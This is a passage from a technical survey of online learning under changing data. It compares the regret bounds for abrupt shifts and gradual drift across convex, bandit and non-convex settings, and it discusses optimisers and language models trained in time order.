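Navsalkar, Zhou and Tzoumas (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics*, use no labels. Their drone follows a target that may change how it moves. Several predictors, with different learning rates and other settings, learn the target's motion from scratch. At each step, a weighting rule picks one according to recent accuracy, and the drone uses that predictor's output to plan its path.

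They measure dynamic regret against a controller that knows the target's motion in advance. If one predictor can represent the motion exactly throughout, the expected regret is of order T^(3/4). If the best predictor changes κ times, the bound becomes

κ^(1/4) T^(3/4) + √(κT) + √(T Σ ‖ε_t‖²),

up to logarithmic factors, where ε_t is the error that remains even with the best predictor. For 10,000 steps with no such error, the bound rises from 1,000 without switches to about 2,400 with 16 switches, ignoring constants. If κ is proportional to T, so is the bound, and it gives no useful guarantee. The proof assumes that tracking errors stay bounded and that small prediction errors cause only small changes in the drone's inputs and future costs.

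Navsalkar and colleagues tested the method with two small drones. In one flight, the target flew a figure of eight, then evaded the pursuer at random, then returned to the figure of eight. Their method had the lowest average tracking error in this test and two others, while competing methods with fixed settings did well on some types of motion and badly on others. The theory does not fully match the test with the evasive target. The regret bound compares two controllers that follow the same target path, but a fleeing target would have taken a different path if the other controller had been flying the pursuer.

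## Whether abrupt shifts are harder than gradual drift

Abrupt shifts cause the largest single errors, but gradual drift often has the larger bound on total loss when both sources change by the same amount overall. The noise, how the learner adapts, and whether the drift can suddenly change direction also affect which causes more actual loss.

### The same total change in two forms

Suppose two sources each move a target between −1 and 1, crossing the full range 50 times in 100,000 steps. The first makes each crossing in a single jump of size 2, while the second moves 0.001 per step and takes 2,000 steps to cross. Both targets move a total distance of 100.

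The jumps clearly cause a higher peak loss. A learner that has been correctly predicting −1 loses 4 when the target jumps to 1. Some of this loss is unavoidable if the learner can't foresee the jump. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, show this with a target that takes the value 1 or −1 at random at the start of each block. A guess of x has an expected loss of 1 + x², so every learner loses at least 1 on average at the first step of each block.

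Under drift, a learner that was accurate a moment ago is still nearly accurate. Even a prediction held fixed for 247 steps, the best segment length in the earlier drift calculation, is off by less than 0.25, so its squared loss stays below 0.0625. If a machine works safely with squared errors of up to 1, this drift never causes a failure, but any of the jumps can. The brain-computer interface tests of Wilson and colleagues, described earlier, also suggest that abrupt shifts are harder to handle than drift.

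Drift looks worse than jumps once we add up the losses. After a jump, the source stays constant for about 2,000 steps, so the learner incurs an extra loss L once and then predicts well. With L = 10, the extra loss over all 51 constant stretches is at most 510. Under drift, what the learner has learned keeps going out of date. The bound derived earlier for a drifting observation map is about 0.061 per step, or 6,080 in total, which is about twelve times the bound for jumps. If the learner doesn't know when the jumps happen or how fast the source drifts, the extra loss per segment rises from 10 to about 102, and the total bounds rise to about 5,200 for jumps and 28,600 for drift.

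Small jumps behave like drift. A thousand jumps of 0.1, one every 100 steps, also add up to 100. Relearning after each one adds about 10,000 to the regret, which is more than the bound for drift. A learner does better by relearning only at every third jump. Its prediction is then off by 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on three successive 100-step stretches, which adds 100 · (0 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 5 to the 10 from relearning, for a regret of 15 per 300 steps, or about 5,000 in total. With the total distance fixed at 100, the regret from relearning after every jump exceeds the drift bound at about 600 jumps, each of size about 0.16.

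### How noise changes the ranking

These figures are all upper bounds, so a smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean a smaller loss. If the learner sees the target without noise, it can predict the last value it saw. It then loses 4 at each of the 50 large jumps, or 200 in total, but only 0.1 over the whole drift. Drift is far easier in this case because one observation reveals everything about the current source.

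When readings are noisy, the learner has to average several of them, and drift limits how many it can use. The table gives the total squared distance between prediction and target for two simple learners. The learner facing jumps detects each jump after one wrong prediction and averages all readings since then. The learner facing drift averages a fixed number of recent readings, chosen to suit the noise.

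| Standard deviation of the noise | 50 jumps of 2 | Drift of 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 204 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 304 | 476 |

The jumps add at least 200 to the learner's loss, however little noise there is, and noise adds little more because the learner can average over long constant stretches. Almost all the loss from drift comes from noise. At a noise standard deviation of 0.5, drift causes somewhat more loss than the jumps. If the learner needs one more reading to notice each jump, the loss from the jumps rises by up to 200, and the two sources cause about the same loss.

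### Rates for convex losses

For losses that are only convex, the best possible rate for dynamic regret is √(T(1 + P_T)), which depends on the comparator's path length P_T but not on whether the comparator jumps or drifts. With T = 100,000 and P_T = 100, the rate is about 3,180 in both cases, before constants.

A bound based on the number of switches, k, grows as √(kT). Assos and colleagues sketch why no algorithm can do better in general. They divide the run into k + 1 equal blocks and give each block its own random linear losses. In each block, the end of the range that turns out better in hindsight beats any learner by about √(T/k), which adds up to about √(kT) over the whole run. For 50 jumps, √(kT) is about 2,240, close to the path-length figure. For a thousand jumps of 0.1, it is 10,000, so the path length gives a much better bound.

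A burst of abrupt shifts can also cause much less regret than the same shifts spread out. Pasteris, Hicks and colleagues (2024), in *Online Convex Optimisation*, prove a lower bound on regret for every way of cutting the run into segments, and their algorithm, RESET, matches it for all of them at once. The rate is the sum of the square roots of the segment lengths. If 50 jumps are evenly spaced over 100,000 steps, this sum is about 2,260. If they all fall within the first 1,000 steps, it is only about 540, since the source then stays fixed for the remaining 99,000 steps.

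### Rates for curved losses

The difference between abrupt shifts and gradual drift is clearer when losses are curved. Relearning after a switch adds little regret when the loss is strongly convex. For k switches, Assos and colleagues give an upper bound of order k · log² T and a lower bound of order k. For drift, the best possible rate is T^(1/3) P_T^(2/3), up to logarithms, which Wang and colleagues obtained with their random comparator. The drift bound used above has the same form, since at the best segment length it equals about 1.3 · L^(2/3) T^(1/3) V^(2/3), where V is the total distance that the observation map moves.

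Ignoring logarithms, the rate is 50 for the 50 jumps and 1,000 for the drift. The gap widens as runs get longer. If T grows a thousandfold while the number of switches and the path length stay fixed, the rate for drift rises tenfold, while the rate for switches grows only through its logarithmic factors.

At realistic lengths, though, the logarithms can close most of the gap. For 100,000 steps, log² T is about 133, which raises the 50 to about 6,600. The drift bound of Wang and colleagues contains a factor of about log^(4/3) T, or 26, which raises the 1,000 to 26,000, so the ratio shrinks from twenty to about four. Including the logarithms for only one kind of change could even reverse the ranking.

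The constants are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues state in full the switching bound they build on. For squared loss with guesses and targets between −1 and 1, it comes to about 190 million for 50 switches in 100,000 steps, although the regret can't exceed 400,000, or 4 per step. We can use the rates to predict which kind of change adds more regret in the very long run, but not in a run of this length.

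### Abrupt shifts that bring back an old source

A shift may return the learner to a source it has seen before, as when somebody keeps swapping the pendulum's two arms. Suppose the best set of d weights switches k times among only m settings. For exp-concave losses, the usual method of running copies of a learner started at different times has regret of order dk, up to logarithms, because it relearns all d weights after every switch. In principle, a learner could learn each setting once and then only recognise it when it returns, which would reduce the order to md + k. With 20 weights, two settings and a thousand switches, md + k is 1,040, while dk is 20,000.

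The known way to achieve this treats every point on a fine grid of weights as a separate predictor, so its running time grows exponentially with d. Assos and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can reach md + k if a conjecture about random networks is true. The conjecture is that no fast algorithm can reliably detect a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network whose links each join several points. Under this assumption, any fast algorithm must have regret of at least roughly k√d on some problems, which is about 4,500 in the example. The best rate for fast algorithms therefore lies between k√d and dk. For strongly convex losses, remembering old settings helps little, because the regret from relearning doesn't grow with d.

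### Noisy targets that both jump and drift

Baby and Wang (2019), in *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, treat jumps and drift as members of a single class. A learner forecasts a target from noisy readings with standard deviation σ. Over n steps, the target may move a total distance of at most C, which they call its total variation. It can jump, drift or do one after the other. Their algorithm's total squared error is at most of order

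n^(1/3) C^(2/3) σ^(4/3) + (sum of the squared steps),

up to logarithms and two small terms. They also prove a lower bound for the whole class that matches its worst case up to a logarithm.

The first term is the same for the 50 jumps and the drift. The second is 200 for the jumps and 0.1 for the drift, so this bound is higher for the jumps, contrary to the comparison based on L. For the jumps, however, the first term is too high. With σ = 0.5 it is about 400, while averaging within the 51 constant stretches adds only about 100 to the loss at the jumps.

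The second term arises because a forecaster can't see future data. Smoothing the data afterwards can use readings from both sides of a jump, but a forecaster mispredicts the jump before it can adjust. Baby and Wang find that forecasting is strictly harder than smoothing when C/σ is much larger than n^(1/4). For 100,000 steps, n^(1/4) is about 18, and in the example with σ = 0.5, C/σ is 200.

They also show that simple learners handle the mixture of jumps and drift badly. A moving average uses one window length for the whole run, but the best length for a jump is very different from the best length for drift. An example is a run of 100,000 steps with σ = 1, in which the target moves from 0 to 1 either in one jump or in a steady rise.

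| Window | One jump | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| 548 readings | 365 | 183 |
| 2,714 readings | 942 | 55 |

The first window is best for the jump and the second for the rise. With the best window for each, a moving average's total error is more than six times as large on the jump as on the rise. This error grows as √n on the jump and as n^(1/3) on the rise, so abrupt change is harder for this learner in total as well as at the worst moment.

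Baby and Wang prove that the same limit applies to every forecaster whose predictions are fixed weighted sums of past readings. Each has an error of at least order √n, up to logarithmic factors, on some target in the class. These forecasters include gradient descent with restarts at fixed times, which Besbes and colleagues used for changing losses.

To do better, the learner has to use the data to decide when to discard old readings. Baby and Wang's algorithm, ARROWS, predicts the average of all readings since its last restart. After each reading, it does the following.

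1. Compare the averages of neighbouring blocks of several lengths, using a standard set of weights called the Haar wavelet.
2. Shrink each difference towards zero, and drop it altogether if noise could explain it.
3. Add up what remains, with more weight on the shorter blocks.
4. Restart the average if the sum exceeds a threshold.

A jump produces a large difference within a few readings, while slow drift has to accumulate before it exceeds the noise. ARROWS therefore restarts more often the faster the target moves. It needs the length of the run and the noise level as inputs, but not C. In an illustration with a target that is smooth in some places and changes sharply in others, ARROWS reached the n^(1/3) rate, while restarted gradient descent and a moving average did not, even with their best settings.

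### Learners that see only the result of their own choice

In all the cases so far, the learner sees the outcome and can work out how any other guess would have done. In a bandit problem, it chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. For example, a website that shows a reader one article gets no data on whether the reader would have clicked on another. A pure sequence predictor doesn't have this limitation.

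Here too, a few large jumps have a lower regret rate than drift with the same total variation V. The rate is √(LT) for L switches (L here is the number of switches, not the segment cost) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) for total variation V. With 50 switches, V = 100 and 100,000 steps, these are about 2,240 and 10,000, ignoring constants and the number of arms.

*Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proves that requiring rewards to change continuously isn't enough to improve on the regret rate for total variation, which allows jumps. If each arm's average reward can move only at a limited speed, with time measured as a fraction of the run, the best possible regret is still of order T^(2/3). If the speed itself can change only gradually, the rate falls to T^(3/5). For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/5) is about 4,000.

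Their proof uses two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one whose reward changes. It divides the run into epochs, each a fraction ε of the whole. In each epoch, the changing arm's reward either stays slightly above 0 or dips slightly below it and returns. Both versions start and end at the same value, so the learner can't use anything before the epoch to predict which one is coming.

If only the reward's speed is limited, it can turn downwards at full speed as soon as the epoch starts, so a dip can be about ε deep. Distinguishing a difference of ε from noise takes about 1/ε² observations, and the epoch has εT steps. The learner therefore can't tell the versions apart in time if εT is at most about 1/ε², and the largest ε that satisfies this is about T^(−1/3). The learner then loses about ε per step, or about T^(2/3) over the whole run.

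If the speed of the drift must change gradually, every dip starts flat and can only be about ε² deep. Detecting it takes about 1/ε⁴ observations, so ε can be as large as T^(−1/5). The loss per step is now ε², which makes the total T^(3/5). Drift is therefore hardest when its slope changes abruptly, and ruling out jumps in the reward itself doesn't make the problem easier. Requiring more smoothness lowers the lower bound further, towards √T, the rate for a source that never changes.

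### A policy for smooth change

The algorithm of Jia and colleagues doesn't estimate any slopes. With two arms, one of them fixed at 0, it works as follows.

1. Start a new epoch and forget all earlier rewards.
2. Choose the changing arm until its total reward in this epoch falls below −B, where B is a set budget.
3. Choose the fixed arm for the rest of the epoch.

The policy makes a mistake when it stops choosing the changing arm and that arm then becomes the better one. This causes large regret only if the reward rises steeply as it crosses 0. If the slope can change only gradually, a steep crossing must be far in time from any moment when the reward was flat, and there is at most one crossing between two neighbouring flat moments. The large regret from a bad epoch is therefore averaged over many epochs with less regret, which allows epochs to be much longer. Ignoring constants and logarithms,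 they can last about 63,000 steps in a run of a million, compared with 10,000 when the slope may change abruptly.

Jia and colleagues tested their policy on clicks on 20 news articles on the Yahoo front page, recorded on 2 October 2011. Each article was an arm and each click a reward. For each simulated second, they drew each article's reward at random from the real visits within half an hour on either side. They compared Rexp3, the restarting method of Besbes and colleagues, with two versions of their policy, one tuned for smooth change and the other for change that has a limited rate but need not be smooth. The version tuned for smooth change had the lowest regret.

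They also fitted regret as a power of the run's length and found exponents of 0.698 and 0.625, close to the theoretical 2/3 and 3/5. They assign the larger exponent to the smooth version, probably by mistake, since this contradicts the theory the experiment is meant to confirm. In a second test, they first fitted smooth curves to the click rates and then found exponents of 0.686 and 0.620.

Jia and colleagues conclude from the first test that it is reasonable to treat the underlying change as smooth. The evidence for this is weak because the simulation draws rewards from an hour-long window. Its average reward is therefore a one-hour moving average, which can't change sharply from one second to the next even if readers' interest did. The shortest runs lasted 45 minutes, less than the length of the window.

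### Adapting without knowing how smooth the change is

The policy of Jia and colleagues needs the smoothness of the rewards as an input. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024) achieves the best possible regret rate for every degree of smoothness, up to logarithmic factors, without this input. Its algorithm, META, comes from earlier work by Suk and Samory Kpotufe. META starts new rounds of exploration at random times and restarts completely only when no arm is safe any more.

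An arm stops being safe once its regret on some interval of τ steps reaches √(Kτ), where K is the number of arms. A significant shift has occurred when every arm has become unsafe. Small changes, and changes that affect all arms equally, don't count. Suk proves that drift can cause only a limited number of significant shifts. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and the number of arms, there are at most about 100 if the only constraint is a limit on how fast rewards change, and about 16 if their speed must also change gradually. Using these counts as L in √(LT) gives 10,000 and about 4,000, the same rates as before. For a learner whose regret depends on the number of significant shifts, drift is therefore comparable to a moderate number of abrupt shifts, and smoother drift to fewer.

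Extra smoothness cannot always lower the regret, because we can draw a very smooth curve through any finite set of rewards, even rewards that jump. If it did, every bandit problem would be as easy as one that never changes. Suk's bound avoids this contradiction because it includes a factor that grows with the degree of smoothness. Suk leaves open whether a smaller factor would do.

### Sources that do both

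Many real sources drift between abrupt shifts. Manegueu, Carpentier and Yu (2021), in *Generalized non-stationary bandits*, prove a bound for this case that adds a term for each kind of change. If the rewards have M stretches and only a speed limit within each, the regret is at most of order

√(KTM) + K^(2/3) T^(2/3),

up to logarithms. With two arms, ten stretches and a million steps, the first term is about 4,500 and the second about 15,900, so most of the bound comes from the drift. The abrupt shifts contribute as much only when there are about 126 stretches.

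Drift with a simple shape adds much less regret. If each arm's reward follows a straight line or a parabola between breaks, the second term disappears and the regret has the same order in T as with constant rewards between breaks, up to logarithmic factors. The regret then depends on how many times the pattern of change breaks, even if the rewards themselves change at every step.

A bound can also use whichever measure of change gives the lower figure. Liu, Baudry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization*, study a learner that picks a point from a continuous range and sees only a noisy value of the loss there. For strongly convex losses, their algorithm has dynamic regret of order

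min{ d√(ST), d^(2/3) V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) },

up to logarithms and lower-order terms. Here S is the number of stretches on which the best point stays fixed, and d is the number of coordinates. They also prove a lower bound of the same order. The table applies the two expressions to the three targets from the start of the section, with d = 1 and squared losses divided by 4 so that they lie between 0 and 1.

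| Target | From the number of stretches | From functional variation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 jumps of 2 | 2,260 | 7,940 |
| 1,000 jumps of 0.1 | 10,000 | 9,090 |
| Drift of 0.001 per step | 100,000 | 9,090 |

Counting stretches gives the smaller bound for the large jumps but is useless for the drift. For the small jumps, the two measures nearly agree, and the bound is the same as for the drift.

The algorithm has to know S and V_T to reach this rate. Without them, the bound for a modified version has an extra term of order √d · T^(3/4), which is about 5,600 here and exceeds the whole bound for the large jumps. Liu and colleagues do not settle whether a learner can reach the best rate without knowing S and V_T.

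Curvature also helps Liu and colleagues' learner less than it helps a learner that sees the whole loss function. Their learner estimates the slope by moving its choice a small distance in a random direction and scaling up the loss it sees. A shorter distance makes the estimate noisier, and a longer one makes it less accurate. The learner's regret on τ steps is therefore of order d√τ, even though the loss is strongly convex, and a switch no longer adds just a power of log T to its regret.

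### The same learner under both kinds of change

*Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Komiyama, Fouché and Honda, 2021) studies one algorithm when rewards stay constant, change abruptly or change gradually. The algorithm combines an ordinary bandit method with ADWIN, which chooses the window of past data to use. ADWIN tests every way of splitting the window in two and discards the older part if the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold. Otherwise, the window keeps growing.

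Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is of order √T for a fixed number of abrupt shifts and δ^(1/3) T for gradual drift at rate δ. With a million steps and δ = 0.000001, the average rewards move by at most 1 over the whole run, yet the regret is of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 for abrupt shifts. The source would have to drift a thousand times more slowly for the two to match. When the source is constant, the regret grows only as log T, while most other methods for changing bandits keep testing inferior arms and still have regret of order √T.

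These guarantees require all arms to change together, as readings from many sensors do when a whole machine changes state. If the only arm that improves is one the learner has stopped choosing, the window contains no evidence of the change. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Komiyama and colleagues found that their algorithm outperformed existing methods for changing bandits under all three kinds of reward. They compared algorithms within each kind of change, so the experiments support using one learner for both abrupt and gradual change but don't establish which is harder for it.

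## Applying regret analysis to non-stationary training data

A training set collected over several years contains data from many sources, and the order in which a model trains on the data determines which type of regret is suitable. Shuffling the data first turns the changes over time into a fixed mixture, so static regret is a sensible measure. If the data arrive in time order, or if a trained model continues training on new data, adaptive and dynamic regret measure how well the model keeps up with the changes. For neural networks, the proven guarantees either assume that the learner can find near-global optima or bound something weaker than the loss, such as its gradient, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

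### Shuffled, ordered and continued training

Shuffling the run whose target is 0 for 500 steps and 1 for the next 500 makes it very close to a series of fair coin flips. Always guessing 1/2 is then about the best any learner can do, and a learner that does so has an adaptive regret of only a few units, which come from chance streaks of the same number. In time order, the same learner had an adaptive regret of 125. Its dynamic regret against the targets is 250 in both orders, but after shuffling this figure measures only the randomness of the order.

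Shuffling also hides which data are recent, so a model trained on the shuffled numbers can't learn that the 1s came later unless each example carries a date or some other clue. With dates, a single fixed rule can predict 0 for early examples and 1 for late examples without any loss.

When training follows time order, adaptive and dynamic regret apply as before, with trained models as the comparators. Both also apply to a curriculum, which sorts the data, for example from easy to hard. But a curriculum is meant to produce a better final model, while regret measures how well the model predicted the data in each stage as it arrived.

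In continued training, the regret sum starts at the first new example, so regret on the first interval measures the extra loss from adapting the old weights. The value of L for that segment therefore depends on those weights. A learner that has come to predict 0 has a loss of 1 when the first 1 arrives, while a fresh learner that predicts 1/2 has a loss of 1/4. For language models, though, the old weights usually help, because most of what a model has learned about grammar and common facts still applies to new text.

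### Future data and old data

A regret bound limits the model's average loss on data as they arrive. It also limits the loss on future data if the examples are independent draws from one mixture, because each guess is then tested on an example that played no part in forming it. The average loss along the stream is therefore a fair estimate of the expected loss of the guesses. If the loss is convex, the average of all the guesses does at least as well as the guesses do on average. This argument, called online-to-batch conversion, applies to shuffled data that the learner sees only once.

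When the source changes, a learner's losses so far measure its performance on past sources, and the gap between those sources and the next one is the discrepancy defined earlier. The learner that repeats the last number has a dynamic regret of 1.25 over the two-halves run, but that figure does not limit its loss if the target jumps again at step 1,001.

This learner forgets its early data. At the end of the run it predicts 1, so it would lose 500 if tested again on the first 500 examples, although it lost only 0.25 on them the first time. Always guessing 1/2 would lose 125 both times. Because regret counts each example only once, a learner can have low adaptive regret and still forget everything that has stopped being useful. If the model should retain old data, its loss on them has to be measured separately.

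A matrix can organise the measurements, with a row for each saved model and a column for each data period. Entries below the diagonal are losses on earlier periods, and entries above it are losses on later ones. Online regret depends on how well each model predicts the next data it receives, so it uses only entries near the diagonal.

### Convexity and the cost of learning late in training

The regret proofs for gradient descent use a tangent line as a lower bound on the loss. This bound can fail for neural networks, because their loss need not be convex in the weights. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might predict a·b·x when the right answer is x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but their average, (0, 0), always predicts 0, so the loss is not convex. Its slope at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. The tangent line at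 that point would wrongly imply that no other weights do better.

Combining copies still works if the learner averages their predictions rather than their weights. Language models use the logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). This loss is exp-concave in that probability, with α = 1. By the argument for Hazan and Seshadhri's method, the total loss of a mixture without pruning over a million predictions is at most ln 1,000,000, or about 14, higher than that of any of its copies. A regret guarantee for the whole learner also requires the copies themselves to have low static regret, which nobody has proved for ordinary training of general networks.

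The bound for K abrupt shifts, (K + 1)(L + c log T), also assumes that L stays the same however long training has lasted. This is true for copies that start from scratch, but training a fresh copy of a large language model is very expensive. Keeping the old weights avoids that expense, but L can then rise if the network gradually becomes slower to learn. If L rose by 1 per cent with each segment, the L terms for a hundred segments would add up to about 170 times the first L, instead of 100 times.

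### Regret for non-convex losses that change

In *Online Non-convex Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Xu and Zhang (2024) prove the same rates for non-convex losses as for convex ones. The dynamic regret is of order T^(2/3)(V_T + 1)^(1/3), where V_T is the functional variation, and the adaptive regret on an interval of length τ is of order √(τ log T). The theorems cover changing data because the losses may change from step to step.

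The base learner is follow-the-perturbed-leader, which at each step adds a small random term to the total past loss and picks the weights that minimise the sum. For dynamic regret, Xu and Zhang restart it at regular intervals and run copies with different restart times. For adaptive regret, they run copies on the geometric intervals of Daniely and colleagues. In both cases, the learner picks one copy at random instead of averaging the copies' weights, because the average of two good sets of weights can be bad.

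The obstacle is the minimisation. The theorems assume a solver that finds nearly the best weights for any such sum, which is NP-hard for general non-convex losses. Xu and Zhang reply that simple methods such as stochastic gradient descent often find good approximate optima quickly. Even so, a run of a million steps would require about 19 million of these optimisations across all the copies, which is infeasible for a sizeable network.

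Local regret is much easier to control. It adds up the size of the slope at each step, so it measures how far the weights are from a point where gradient descent would stop. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Hallak, 2026) proves that no learner can keep local regret growing more slowly than T if the losses can change without limit. If the total change in their slopes is limited, a form of gradient descent can achieve this slower growth, even with one slope calculation per step. These results also cover changing data, but they require smooth losses, which rules out some common network designs. Low local regret implies low dynamic regret if the losses are convex, but for non-convex losses it implies only a small slope, and the slope is zero at the useless weights (0, 0) in the example above.

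Earlier work often measured the slope of the average loss over a recent window. Hallak gives a simple example where this measure fails. Suppose the loss alternates between x and −x, with x between −1 and 1. Over any window with an even number of steps, the average loss is zero for every x, so a learner that always chooses 0 appears perfect. But the best choice at each step has a loss of −1, so the learner's dynamic regret after 1,000 steps is 1,000.

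### Optimisers as online learners

Online learning has a second use in training, which is easy to confuse with learning from changing data. In *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion*, Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona (2023) use an online learner to choose the updates to the weights rather than the weights themselves.

1. The learner picks an update Δ, which moves the weights from x to x + Δ.
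2. The algorithm computes a noisy gradient g at a random point on the line between x and x + Δ.
3. It charges the learner the linear loss g·Δ and shows it g.

The average slope along a line, multiplied by the length of the line, is the change in height. The learner's expected loss is therefore exactly the expected change in the training loss F, even if F is not convex. Now divide training into blocks of n updates. In each block, let the comparator always take a step of size D directly against the block's average gradient. If the average gradients stayed large, this comparator would keep reducing F, and so would any learner with low regret against it. F can't fall below its minimum F*, so the average gradients have to be small. After M updates from starting weights x_0, their average size is at most

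(F(x_0) − F*)/(DM) + R/(DM) + σ/√n,

where R is the expected switching regret and σ the standard deviation of the gradient noise.

A learner that restarts for each block needs on the order of 1/(ε³δ) gradients to reach an average gradient of size ε over points within a distance δ. The previous best was 1/(ε⁴δ), so halving ε now takes eight times as many gradients instead of sixteen. Cutkosky and colleagues prove that the new rate is optimal when ε is at most of order δ.

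This theorem doesn't cover changing data, because it assumes that F is fixed and the samples are independent. The linear losses change only because the weights move. A 2026 successor, *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, keeps both assumptions. If F did change, the same calculation would add at most V/(DM) to the bound, where V is the functional variation of F. But the gradients within a block would then belong to different losses and could cancel. If the losses alternated between x and −x, the gradients would cancel completely, so the bound would have the same flaw as the windows that Hallak criticises.

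The conversion also helps to explain Adam, the most common optimiser for language models. Ahn, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam optimizer via Online Learning of Updates*, start from follow-the-regularised-leader, a method that picks the decision with the smallest total past loss plus a penalty on size. It never forgets, so it copes badly with a changing comparator. If the learner discounts older losses by a factor β per step, and scales its step to the size of recent gradients, its update for each weight becomes

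−α · Σ β^(t−s) g_s / √(Σ (β^(t−s) g_s)²).

This is Adam with one discount factor for both sums and without its small corrections. If updates and gradients are at most 1 in size, its dynamic regret against a sequence of updates with path length P is of order

1/√(1 − β) + P/(1 − β) + T√(1 − β).

The second term grows when the learner forgets old data too slowly, and the third grows when it forgets too quickly. For a million steps and P = 100, the sum is about 317,000 with β = 0.9, about 88,000 with β = 0.9966, and over a million with β = 0.9999.

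This result does not show that Adam follows changing data well, because the comparator is a sequence of updates and F is again fixed when Ahn and colleagues apply it to training. The same limit applies to the newer Adam theorems in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They relax an earlier requirement that Adam's second discount factor equal the square of its first, but they assume bounded gradients. The paper's dynamic regret bounds for linear and logistic regression do allow the data to change, but those losses are convex.

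*Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studies Adam when the data distribution changes over time. It bounds the distance between the weights and a moving optimum, and compares Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam averages past gradients, which reduces noise, but old gradients point towards where the optimum used to be. In simulations of least squares and three non-convex problems, SGD did better when drift dominated and Adam did better when noise dominated. An earlier paper, *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026), found a similar lag for SGD with momentum, which also averages past gradients.

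The simulations are better evidence than the theorem. Adam's bound on the squared distance contains the term β₁²L²R²/(μ²ε²). Here β₁ is the discount factor for gradients, L limits how fast the gradient changes, R is the largest distance between two permitted sets of weights, μ measures curvature after Adam's rescaling, and ε is Adam's stabilising constant. The assumptions imply that μ is at most L/ε, so this term is at least β₁²R². With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the term is at least 0.81R² before constants, and the squared distance can't exceed R² anyway. Sahu and colleagues also prove a bound without the curvature assumption, but it limits only a measure of slope.

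### Language models trained in time order

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in order from May 2013 to July 2024. In the largest runs, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on about 2.9 billion for each later month, for a total of 440 billion. For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff. Together these seven used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the model trained month by month.

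Some runs used replay, which mixes data from earlier months into each update. The table gives the average loss on held-out pages, relative to a model trained from scratch on all 114 months.

| Training method | Older months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
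| Half replay, with learning rates that fall from month to month | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

A model trained only on new data predicts the current month best and forgets the most. Its average loss on older months is 0.082 higher than the reference model's, so its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) is about 8.5 per cent higher. Replaying old data half of the time removes most of this gap but raises the loss on the current month by 0.018. Giving every month an equal share of the training data works less well in the long run, because by the last month less than 1 per cent of the data is new.

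Li and colleagues call these figures regret, but they differ from regret in online learning. The reference model was trained on all the months, including those the evaluated model has not yet reached. The current month's loss is measured after training on that month, whereas online learning measures it before. The reference model was also trained on only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the 440-billion-token runs, so training in time order may still hurt performance even when the figure is near zero. Li and colleagues report that gaps remain when the token counts match.

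All the methods do much worse on later months than on the current one, which illustrates that low loss along the stream is weak evidence of low loss on future data. But the method made little difference on 22 general tasks that don't depend on dates. The continually trained models scored between 48.8 and 50.1, and the reference model scored 50.6. When Li and colleagues trained the first month's model on all the later months at once, it scored 49.9.

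### Small and large shifts in continued training

The benefit of replay depends on how fast the data changes, which varies across the web. With training on new data only, the relative loss on later months was 0.059 for Wikipedia pages, 0.099 for news and 0.145 for the web as a whole. Replaying half of the time slightly lowered the relative loss on the current month as well for Wikipedia pages, from 0.015 to 0.013, but raised it for the whole web, from −0.011 to 0.007.

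The documentation of two software libraries shows a sharper contrast. For NumPy, which dates from 1995, half replay lowered the loss at matching dates from 0.070 to 0.038. For PyTorch, which appeared in 2016, it raised the loss from −0.002 to 0.032, and an equal share for every month raised it to 0.119. Much of the replayed data came from before PyTorch existed. Choosing a window involves the same trade-off. The comparison is only suggestive evidence about the size of a shift, because the web also contains different amounts of text about the two libraries.

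The size of each update matters too. The best peak learning rate for the monthly updates was a thirtieth of the rate in the initial training. Two studies from 2023 and 2024, which used at most seven rounds of continued training, had advised raising the rate back to roughly its initial level. Li and colleagues think their finding differs from this advice because their rounds are smaller and more frequent.

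### Curricula compared with shuffled data

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tests the effects of data order and data selection separately. For three curricula, the researchers took the data used before the curriculum run's best checkpoint, shuffled them and trained a new model. The shuffled selection beat a random baseline, so part of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest examples. The ordered version did better still, but the researchers chose the cut-off from the ordered run's performance, which favours that version.

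*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three linguistic curricula for Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. The models went through the same phases of learning under every order. In the smaller models, random order produced noisier gradients and larger late spikes in a measure of stability, but these differences were smaller in the larger models. Sorting by linguistic difficulty also changed when different kinds of text appeared, so the study doesn't show whether difficulty or subject matter caused the differences.

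### Abrupt and gradual changes of the data

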